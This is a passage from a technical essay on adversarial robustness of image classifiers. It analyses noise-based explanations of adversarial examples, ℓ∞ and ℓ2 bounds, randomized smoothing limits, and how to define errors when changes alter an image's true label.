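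Franceschi and colleagues have some evidence about this for real networks. They studied noise that changes every value by a random amount up to some limit. For a flat boundary with perpendicular vector w, the limit at which such noise causes a given error rate is roughly the ℓ∞ adversarial distance times ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, multiplied by a constant that depends on the error rate. If the classifier uses only one pixel value, this ratio is 1, and random noise is almost as effective as an adversary. If w points in a random direction, the ratio is about 0.8√n, where n is the number of pixel values.

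They estimated the constant on a linear digit classifier, then used it with the factor for a random direction to predict how much noise the ImageNet network VGG-19 would tolerate on 200 photographs. The predictions were close for several shapes of noise, including this one. The predictions would have been inaccurate if the network's decision boundary had depended on only a few pixel values.

They also applied the formula to rounding, since storing a picture with fewer brightness levels changes each value by a roughly random amount. From the ℓ∞ adversarial distances of 8,000 photographs, they again made good predictions, this time of how few levels VGG-19 could tolerate. Most photographs kept their label with only eight levels. By their formula, a photograph that tolerates eight levels and no fewer has an error within about a tenth of one step on the 255-step brightness scale. The consistency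 claim therefore seems to hold in ℓ∞ for this ordinary network, if we also assume that its boundaries face in typical directions.

### The same bound, with much less force

The isoperimetric bound needs no assumption about direction. The largest change to any one pixel value is never greater than the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a noisy picture with an error within an ℓ2 distance of 0.233 also has one within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.233. The median ℓ∞ distance from noisy pictures to the error set is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same bound as for ℓ2.

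This number cannot simply be divided by √n for an ℓ∞ adversary, even though such an adversary can change every value at once. Suppose a classifier makes an error exactly when the red value of one particular pixel rises more than 0.233 above its original level. At σ = 0.1, this happens to 1% of noisy copies. Changing the other 3,071 values has no effect, so half of the noisy copies are at least 0.233 from an error in ℓ∞ as well. More generally, Prescott and colleagues proved that the isoperimetric inequality extends to every ℓp norm with p of at least 2. When p is greater than 2 and the noise is equally strong in every direction, a boundary perpendicular to one pixel axis attains the bound.

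An ℓ2 change of 0.233 is invisible, but an ℓ∞ limit of 0.233 lets each value change by 59 steps, more than seven times the usual 8. At σ = 0.1, the network would have to mislabel 38% of the noisy pictures for the theorem to guarantee that at least half of them are within 8 steps of an error. An error rate of 1% would be enough only if the noise were much lighter, with σ at about 3.4 steps. The implication claim is still true under ℓ∞, but at realistic error rates it usually doesn't guarantee errors within the range an ℓ∞ defence has to cover.

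### A digit classifier that resists small changes but not noise

Ordinary networks may have boundaries that face in typical directions, but ℓ∞ adversarial training pushes a network away from such boundaries. In an appendix, Ford and colleagues tested a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on MNIST digits against changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel value. Under attacks of that size, the network labels about 89% of digits correctly, which matches the 10.7% attack success rate in Mahloujifar and colleagues' comparison. The table shows its accuracy under random changes.

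| Random change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, level 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise restricted to the 100 directions in which digits vary most | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Spatial distortion | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Ford and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier research. Most MNIST pixels are almost exactly black (0) or white (1), so a network can learn to threshold them. Suppose it first replaces every value below 0.5 with 0 and every value above 0.5 with 1. This removes any change of up to 0.3. With a flat boundary, an ℓ∞ attack works because hundreds of small changes add up, but the threshold removes each change before that can happen. No error can then be closer than 0.5 in ℓ∞ to a black-and-white digit, however many pixels the rest of the network uses.

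Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so at σ = 0.3 it pushes about 5% of pixels, or 37 of the 784, across a threshold of 0.5. Each reaches the next layer as a full-strength speck. The threshold could also be elsewhere, because any level between 0.3 and 0.7 protects against the training attacks. If it is just above 0.3, almost one black pixel in six turns white, and the typical error per black pixel is 0.4, compared with 0.3 in the original noise and 0.22 with a threshold at 0.5. A badly placed threshold can therefore make noise worse, and a network that never saw full-strength specks in training may handle them poorly. Pepper noise changes scattered pixels completely, so no threshold can remove it.

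This is a counterexample to the consistency claim. As Ford and colleagues reply, the network's boundary is not flat, but that means training against one norm can remove the flatness the prediction relies on. I would still hesitate to generalise from it to photographs, because their pixel values take every level from black to white. Any threshold therefore has many values close to it, and a small change would push those across.

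### Can added noise guarantee robustness in ℓ∞?

Randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies, turns a low error rate in noise into a guaranteed ℓ2 distance. Changing each of an image's n values by at most t moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at most t√n, so dividing the guaranteed distance by √n gives a guarantee in ℓ∞. At σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the ℓ∞ guarantee is about 1.1/255 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.15/255 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit file can record.

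Heavier noise gives a larger guarantee if the error rate stays low. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked whether noise with a different distribution could do better. Their first theorem covers any noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric distribution. The table shows the least noise that, according to this theorem, could guarantee 8 steps at a 1% error rate, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

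| Picture | σ needed with Gaussian noise | Lower limit on σ for any independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet, 150,528 values | 5.2 | 1.7 |

A better distribution could at best reduce the required noise to a third. On ImageNet, the noise would still exceed the full range from black to white.

The proof uses the classifier in the last row of the first table, which uses only the sum of all pixel values. However the noise in a single value is distributed, its total effect on the sum is close to a bell curve with standard deviation σ√n. An adversary who adds t to every value shifts the sum by nt, so a t of the order of σ/√n is enough to change the classifier's output.

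Kumar and colleagues show that noise spread evenly over a box does much worse than Gaussian noise, even though an ℓ∞ limit also describes a box around the picture. With this noise at σ = 0.1, the guarantee for a CIFAR-10 picture is below 0.03 of a step, even if the network never errs in noise. When every value shifts by 0.02 of a step, the shifted box overlaps only half of the original, because each of the 3,072 dimensions removes a little of the overlap. A classifier could give one label to the points found only in the original box and another to those found only in the shifted box.

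Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, also allowed noise that varies jointly across pixels. A guarantee can hold for every possible network only if noise shifted by a permitted change is hard to tell from the original noise, since a network that could tell them apart would be a counterexample. An ℓ∞ limit of t permits changes of length t√n in at least n/2 perpendicular directions, so the noise must be wide in all of them. By combining these requirements, they proved that the variance must grow in proportion to n for at least 99% of pixel values. They concluded that dividing the Gaussian guarantee by √n gives nearly the best possible result.

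"Almost" refers to the growth with n, because the constants are loose. For an ImageNet photograph, a limit of 8 steps and a vote of 75% to 25%, their theorem requires a typical noise of about 0.61 per value, while Gaussian noise would need 18. Ford and colleagues' ImageNet network still labelled about 60% of photographs correctly at σ = 0.6. So the theorem alone does not rule out that noise that varies jointly across pixels could give a useful guarantee at this limit.

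These limits apply to guarantees based only on vote shares. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes attempts to get larger guarantees by using additional information, such as the assumption that natural pictures vary in relatively few ways. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a dimension problem for ℓ2 too, citing an upper limit on the guarantee that contains a factor of 5/√n. But for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the other factor grows like σ√n, so the limit stays near 5σ and does not imply that the ℓ2 guarantee shrinks as the ℓ∞ guarantee does.

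The isoperimetric bound and the voting guarantee are equal in ℓ2 (0.233 in the running example), but in ℓ∞ the bound is 59 steps and the guarantee is about one step.

### Changes that are large in every norm

Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that it is usually a large one in any ℓp norm. If the left half of a CIFAR-sized picture is black and the right half is white, shifting it one pixel to the right turns 32 pixels from white to black. That is an ℓ∞ change of 1 and an ℓ2 change of 9.8, whereas noise at σ = 0.1 has an ℓ2 norm of only about 5.5.

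Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list many other changes that researchers have used in attacks, including spatial distortions, shifts in colour, artificial weather and patches. In a patch attack, the adversary can change the pixels by any amount, but only inside a small region.

If the boundary is flat, a change δ of any of these kinds causes an error when w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ is greater than d. We can get d from the noise error rate and the permitted δ from the threat model, but we don't know w. Suppose again that a boundary at distance 0.233 depends equally on all 3,072 values. A patch of three by three pixels contains 27 values, and changing each by 0.5 in the right direction moves the picture 0.244 towards the boundary, just enough to cross it. If the boundary depends mainly on other parts of the picture, the same patch moves the picture very little towards it.

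A shift offers the adversary far less choice. If the change it makes has no particular relation to w, the shift in the black-and-white picture has about a 9% chance of crossing the boundary. But that assumption is doubtful, since Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on shifted pictures, which should make such changes less likely to cross the boundary. The estimate also requires the boundary to stay flat out to a distance of 9.8, farther than most measurements of flatness reach.

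Ford and colleagues altered a photograph so that it still looked similar but was farther from the original in ℓ2 than an unrelated test photograph that the network also got wrong. The network called both the altered and the unrelated photograph "elephant", and in a slice containing both, they lay in one connected region. Ford and colleagues suggest that a defence against changes of this kind would have to remove errors at distances comparable to those between unrelated pictures. One slice is weak evidence for that, but if they are right, an error-free region of radius 0.5 or even 5 would not protect against such changes.

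The MNIST network resisted most ℓ∞ attacks, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer, Adams and colleagues changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit. They also drew straight lines at random across the digits, without using any information about the network, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. For a typical digit, that is an error rate of about 11% per line, so counting errors under random lines would have exposed this weakness.

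### A noise distribution for each threat model

We might be able to repair the noise account by comparing each attack with random changes of the same kind, instead of always with Gaussian noise. For example, we could compare spatial attacks with random distortions and patch attacks with random patches.

The repair needs a theorem to replace the isoperimetric inequality. Its general form uses the minimum that Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated for natural pictures. For randomly changed copies of one picture, let h be the smallest share of copies that can lie within ε of an error set, given a noise error rate of at least μ. By definition, at least a share h of the copies then have an error within ε, for any type of noise and any distance measure. It is hard to prove that h exceeds one half when μ is around 1% and ε is much smaller than a typical random change. The isoperimetric inequality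 proves this for Gaussian noise and ℓ2, and the one-pixel classifier shows that Gaussian noise gives no better guarantee for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2.

The theorem already applies to some spatial distortions. Ford and colleagues produced their random distortions from a list of Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, which determines how the pixels move. The isoperimetric inequality applies to the set of lists that cause errors, just as it does to the set of noisy pictures that cause errors. The adversarially trained network's average error rate under these distortions is 6.8%. If that share of distortions fools the network on a given digit, then at least half of the random lists are within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 from one that fools it. A list with two numbers for each of the 784 pixels would typically have an ℓ2 norm of about 40, so a small adjustment to a random distortion would be enough.

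Shifting an image horizontally and vertically involves only two numbers. At a 1% error rate under Gaussian shifts, the nearest error is at most 2.33σ away, and only about 7% of random shifts are longer than that. The theorem is still true, but it no longer implies that an adversary can succeed with a much smaller change than a random one would need. A large gap between random and chosen changes requires many independent ways of changing the image, whether through pixel values or something else.

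Even for the longer list, the guarantee starts from an already distorted picture. To extend it to the undistorted picture, we would again have to assume that the boundary is nearly flat, this time in the space of lists. The distance also has to match the threat model. If the threat model limits how far any one pixel may move, the distance is again an ℓ∞ norm, now on the list, and the bound is weaker.

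With patches, the difficulty is that the size of the error rate doesn't matter, as long as it isn't zero. The adversary has no distance limit inside the patch, so if any random patch causes an error, an adversary with the same choices can use that patch, and no theorem is needed to show this. An unlimited adversary can use a patch that random sampling would find once in 10⁵⁰ tries as easily as one it would find once in ten, but a tester would find the rarer patch much harder to discover.

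The repaired account would therefore be a collection of separate claims, only some with useful theorems, and it would need another claim for each new kind of attack. Existing defences do not suggest that success against one kind brings much protection against the rest. Dai and colleagues report that, on a benchmark with a wide range of attacks, the best defence was only 3.3% robust against the attack most effective against it. They argue that defenders should plan to update their networks quickly after new attacks appear, because nobody can list them all in advance.

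### How often do attackers need small changes?

In 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that no person could notice, and could not find a compelling one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the match will accept visible changes. Spammers compose image advertisements from scratch, so they have no original picture to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over without knowing anything about machine learning.

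In most of their examples, the attacker has to preserve some content or avoid looking suspicious, or faces neither constraint. This weakens the practical case for treating small-norm robustness as security. It doesn't weaken the noise account's explanation of why small changes work, which was a scientific puzzle before anyone proposed defences.

If an attacker can submit any picture, the simplest method is to try ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. This is called the test set attack. The adversarial examples it finds are ordinary test errors, and explaining them requires neither noise nor geometry. By this standard, adversarial training made the MNIST network worse, since its error rate on clean digits was 1.6%, twice that of the ordinary network.

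Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the volume of the error set is usually not what matters for security, and that we should ask how easily attackers can find errors, whether they can repeat them, and whether the errors carry over to other networks. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, depending on the slope of the network's output. For each picture and size of change, this produces a single point. Random noise has no chance of hitting that point, yet on most undefended networks it is very likely to be an error.

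His objection applies to any noise distribution, even one well matched to the threat. He proposed weighting accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are likely to appear. The paper reproduces a comparison using ℓ∞ attacks, in which one defended network was a better choice than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs.

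## What counts as an error when an image has been changed?

Counting a network's errors on changed images requires a correct label for each one, but datasets have labels only for the originals. Ford and colleagues assume that a noisy or perturbed image keeps its original label, as is common in tests on distorted images. This constant-label assumption is safe for a panda with an invisible change of length 0.189, but less safe for a photograph under noise at σ = 0.6, or for a handwritten digit when an adversary may change every pixel by 0.3.

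### Three definitions

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) found three definitions of an adversarial error in the literature. The definitions differ in what they compare the network's answer on the changed picture with.

- Prediction change compares it with the network's answer on the original picture.
- Corrupted instance compares it with the correct label of the original picture.
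- Error region compares it with the correct label of the changed picture.

The definitions agree if the network labels the original image correctly and the change doesn't alter the correct label. Ford and colleagues define errors by the correct label of the changed image, which under their assumption is the same as the original's.

A small example shows how far the definitions can differ. Suppose pictures vary along one direction from cat to dog. The correct label changes at position 0, but the network's label changes only at 0.1. Picture A, at −0.2, is a cat, and the network labels it correctly. Picture B, at 0.05, is a dog, but the network labels it a cat. The table gives the noise error rate at σ = 0.1 and the distance to the nearest error.

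| Definition | A: noise error rate | A: distance | B: noise error rate | B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 0.13% | 0.3 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Corrupted instance | 0.13% | 0.3 | 69% | 0 |
| Error region | 2.1% | 0.2 | 38% | 0 |

If noise moves picture A past 0.1, the network calls it a dog, which is now correct. The first two definitions count that answer as an error. They also miss the real mistakes, which occur between 0 and 0.1, where the network still calls dogs cats.

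The Gaussian isoperimetric bound applies to error sets of any shape, so it holds under all three definitions as long as the noise error rate is measured under the same definition. The half-space formula can fail under the error-region definition, because the errors here form a slab between two boundaries. If training moved the network's boundary from 0.1 to 0.001, picture A's noise error rate would fall to about 0.05%, and the formula would predict the nearest error at 0.33, although it would still be at 0.2.

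If the two boundaries coincided, the slab would vanish and the network would have no errors at any distance. Diochnos and colleagues stress that only the error-region definition gives a perfect classifier this result. Under the other two definitions, a perfect classifier would still have an "error" 0.2 away from picture A and a noise error rate of 2.3%.

They also studied a task in which each input is a string of random zeros and ones. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when four particular bits are all 1, but a learned rule requires those four and 36 others to be 1. The learned rule almost always answers "no", and an adversary has to flip about 20 bits on average to change its answer to "yes". The adversary can make the answer wrong by setting just the four relevant bits to 1, which takes about two flips on average. Measuring robustness by prediction change therefore makes this rule look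 about ten times as robust as it is.

Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition and treat the others as approximations to it. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually can't measure error-region mistakes, because they have no labels for the changed images. The obvious way to get these labels is to ask people.

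### When does noise destroy the label?

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to identify ten dog breeds in ImageNet photographs. The participants first studied example photographs of each breed and could look at them again during the test. Dodge and Karam added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 40 to 200, or about 0.16 to 0.78 if black is 0 and white is 1.

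On clean photographs, people were right 92.9% of the time, roughly as often as three well-known networks. On noisy photographs, people were much more accurate than the networks, even after Dodge and Karam had trained the networks further on noisy photographs. People did so well in preliminary tests at a standard deviation of 100, or about 0.39, that Dodge and Karam added stronger noise. The breeds that people confused also tended to differ from those the networks confused.

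The procedure inflates the absolute accuracies. Participants saw each photograph at the heaviest noise first, and a correct answer also counted for every lighter level. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would have about a 41% chance of getting credit at the lightest of the five levels. The networks had the same advantage, so the comparison between networks and people is more reliable than the absolute scores.

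The gap that Ford and colleagues cited from this experiment has since narrowed for distorted pictures in general. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that the best networks were at least as accurate as people on 17 sets of distorted pictures. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, to make the comparison fair to networks that process a picture in a single pass. In *LAION-C* (2025), the best networks matched or slightly outperformed people on new distortions such as mosaics and glitches. Neither result compares people and networks at the specific levels of Gaussian noise used in the bound.

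The human results support the constant-label assumption at the noise levels where the noise account most depends on it. Ford and colleagues' panda and CIFAR-10 examples all had much lighter noise than any Dodge and Karam used. But CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than ImageNet photographs, so the same σ may hide more of their content. It is much less certain that every noisy copy is still recognizable at σ = 0.6, where Ford and colleagues ask for almost no errors.

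If we stop counting a network's errors on noisy copies of an image that people can't read, we should still include those copies in the total, because the remaining copies alone would not follow a Gaussian distribution and the theorem would not apply. If the error rate μ were 1% at σ = 0.1 and half of the errors were on unreadable copies, μ would fall to 0.5%, and the distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) would rise only from 0.23 to 0.26.

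In heavy noise, the correction can be large. If a network mislabels noisy copies of a photograph 40% of the time at σ = 0.6, and people can read only a quarter of the mislabeled copies, then counting only those lowers μ from 40% to 10% and raises the predicted distance from 0.15 to 0.77. The network itself hasn't changed, so if PGD has found a readable image at distance 0.15 that the network gets wrong, that image is still an error, and the half-space model no longer fits.

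### When does a chosen change alter what people see?

An adversary can also change what an image shows while the network's answer stays the same, which is the opposite of the usual attack. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, did this with MNIST digits. For each image, they looked for a training image of a different digit that nearly matched it after a small rotation or shift. They then changed the original towards that image as far as the threat model allowed.

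They made 100 pictures with each automated attack and edited others by hand. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a new label.

| Change | People agreed on a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

An ordinary network gave the new label to 33% of the pictures whose label the automated attack had changed within the limit of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained with that limit gave it to none. These percentages are rough because there were only about twenty such pictures, but every robust network that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than the ordinary one.

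The usual robustness score for MNIST counts a changed answer as a failure even when the digit itself has really changed. These results imply that, with a limit of 0.3, a perfect classifier could withstand attacks on at most about 79% of digits. The adversarially trained MNIST network that Ford and colleagues tested withstands them on about 89%, which is more than a perfect classifier should.

A mathematical guarantee doesn't help if it guarantees the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On their 50 hand-made pictures, the network's labels matched people's only 12% of the time.

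Choosing a smaller limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because some changes that leave the digit the same are larger than the smallest change that turns it into another digit. Under a small limit, the network can still make mistakes on the larger harmless changes, but a large limit requires it to ignore a real change of digit. To avoid this, we would need a distance measure under which every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

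Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of that length was imperceptible. The noisy pandas were even farther from their original, at a distance of about 31, yet they still showed a panda. Chosen and random changes of the same length can differ greatly in their effect on the correct label as well as on a network's answer.

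### How often do attacks spoil the picture?

Tramèr and colleagues changed the correct label on purpose, but ordinary attacks can also change it by accident. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that set a robustness record. It labelled 73.71% of test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

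They then showed the other 2,629 attacked pictures to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that also accepts pictures. They called a picture valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The remaining 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the picture look like another class. The rest were unclear.

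Assuming people would have been right about all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, predicts that networks will also level off at about 90%. The match is suggestive, but three team members are a small and unusual sample, and the scaling law's prediction is extrapolated far beyond any real training run.

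Mistakes that people make even on the clean pictures account for roughly 3 of the missing 9.5 points, and the attacks account for the rest. The estimate implies that people were right about roughly 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures. They were about 25 points more accurate on the clean versions, but still got about 11% of those wrong. Removing all the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

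These attacks can move a picture an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. The errors that Ford and colleagues found for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were mostly much closer to the original image, and changes of 0.1 or 0.2 are unlikely to turn a horse into a deer. The constant-label assumption is therefore a minor problem when explaining why ordinary networks are vulnerable, though it matters more when deciding how robust we can require a network to be.

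A change at a distance of 5 seemed almost invisible on one ImageNet photograph, but Ford and colleagues did not search for changes that suggest another object. Such a change might alter what people see at the same distance. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which small ℓ2 changes, made by attacking robust networks, fooled people on ImageNet photographs. I would treat 5 as a reasonable figure for that photograph, but not as a safe limit for all photographs.

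### Pictures without a single correct label

So far each picture has had one correct label, even if people had to supply it. But a blurry photograph could show either a cat or the back of a dog. If 70% of the photographs that look exactly like it show cats, the best possible classifier answers "cat" and is wrong for the other 30%. The average of this unavoidable error over all pictures is the Bayes error.

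Zhang and Evans's related idea of label uncertainty concerns disagreement about how to label unaltered pictures, not labels that change when someone alters a picture.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, consider a classifier that must give the same label to everything within a certain distance of a picture. This requirement in effect applies each picture's label to its neighbours, so neighbours near the border between two classes receive conflicting labels. Zhang and Sun represent this by blurring each class's distribution over the permitted distance, and prove that blurring can never reduce the Bayes error. In one artificial task with two classes, the Bayes error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.

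For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, they calculated that no classifier could be both correct and robust on more than 67.49% of pictures. The best method with a mathematical guarantee had reached 62.84% by 2023, which seems consistent with that limit. But Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 73.71% against AutoAttack under changes four times as large. A network that withstands the larger changes also withstands the smaller ones, so the limit and this score can both be right only if AutoAttack missed errors on at least 6% of pictures.

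Of the two, the calculated limit is more likely to be wrong. Zhang and Sun had to estimate how each class is distributed over 3,072 dimensions from a limited number of images, and the standard method they used smooths the data. Too much smoothing makes classes appear to overlap when they don't. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that some researchers consider the classes in real image datasets well separated. Ambiguous images do limit robustness, but I don't think we can rely on the calculated limit for CIFAR-10.

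Gaussian noise blurs classes in the same way, so part of the error rate in noise may also be unavoidable. Suppose there were only one cat picture and one dog picture, equally common and a distance of 10 apart. The best boundary would be halfway between them, 5 from each. With noise at σ = 0.6, this best classifier would make an error about four times in 10¹⁷, and at σ = 2 about 0.6% of the time. Real classes contain many pictures, including some that are ambiguous before anyone adds noise, and even light noise can matter for those.

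### Shouldn't people have adversarial examples too?

The theorem behind the noise account isn't specific to neural networks. People also make mistakes on noisy pictures, so it seems they should have adversarial examples too. If they don't, the argument appears to lead to a false conclusion.

A nonzero error rate in noise is not very informative by itself. The best classifier for the two pictures has one, but its nearest "error" is at distance 5, where the cat picture becomes more like the dog picture. This counts as an error only because we keep the original label. For people, we need to know how high the error rate in noise is and whether the mistakes are tied to particular pictures.

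The second condition, that errors form a definite set, holds for a network because it gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture. A person may press the wrong button or stop paying attention. If this happened at random on 1% of trials, the person would have a 1% error rate but no picture that they usually got wrong, so the theorem would have no error set to apply to. To apply the theorem to people, we should count only the noisy pictures that a person gets wrong more than half the time.

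Nobody knows how common those are. In Dodge and Karam's experiment, people gave at most about 1,500 answers at each noise level. Even if every answer had been correct, that would show only that the average error rate was probably below 0.2%. If the rate for one photograph were 0.2% at the lightest noise they tested, a flat boundary would be about 0.45 away. For errors to be more than 5 away, the rate would have to be far lower, too low for any experiment to check.

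People might be that good with clear photographs. But if a person consistently mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies of some photograph at σ = 0.6, the theorem would imply that at least half of the copies had an error within a distance of 1.4. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size alters each colour value by less than 1/255 of its range. This is a surprising prediction about human vision, though it concerns pictures that are already hard to read. It doesn't extend to a clean photograph unless the person's boundary is also nearly flat.

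There is also evidence that adversarial changes affect people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several studies of this, including one by Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), and report that changes made by attacking ordinary networks fooled people only when they had limited time, while changes made by attacking robust networks could fool people who had longer to look.

Whether these are human errors again depends on the definition. If people decide the correct label, a picture that everyone sees as a deer is a deer, even if it began as a horse, so nobody has made a mistake under the error-region definition. The results with limited time are better evidence of human adversarial examples, because people no longer misjudge the same picture when they can look at it properly. We can then treat the slower judgement as the correct label and the hurried one as an error.

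All of these attacks were designed against networks. Nobody can run PGD on a person, so people may misclassify images much closer to the originals than the ones these attacks found. Bartoldson and colleagues report human accuracy of about 90%, but add that this doesn't represent how people would perform under direct attack.

A better test would start with the noise account. Researchers could show people many noisy copies of one photograph, repeat the ones they got wrong, and keep those they consistently mislabelled. Averaging these copies would give an estimate of the direction of the human boundary, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network. If the boundary is nearly flat, researchers could use the error rate to predict how far the photograph has to move in that direction before people change their answer.
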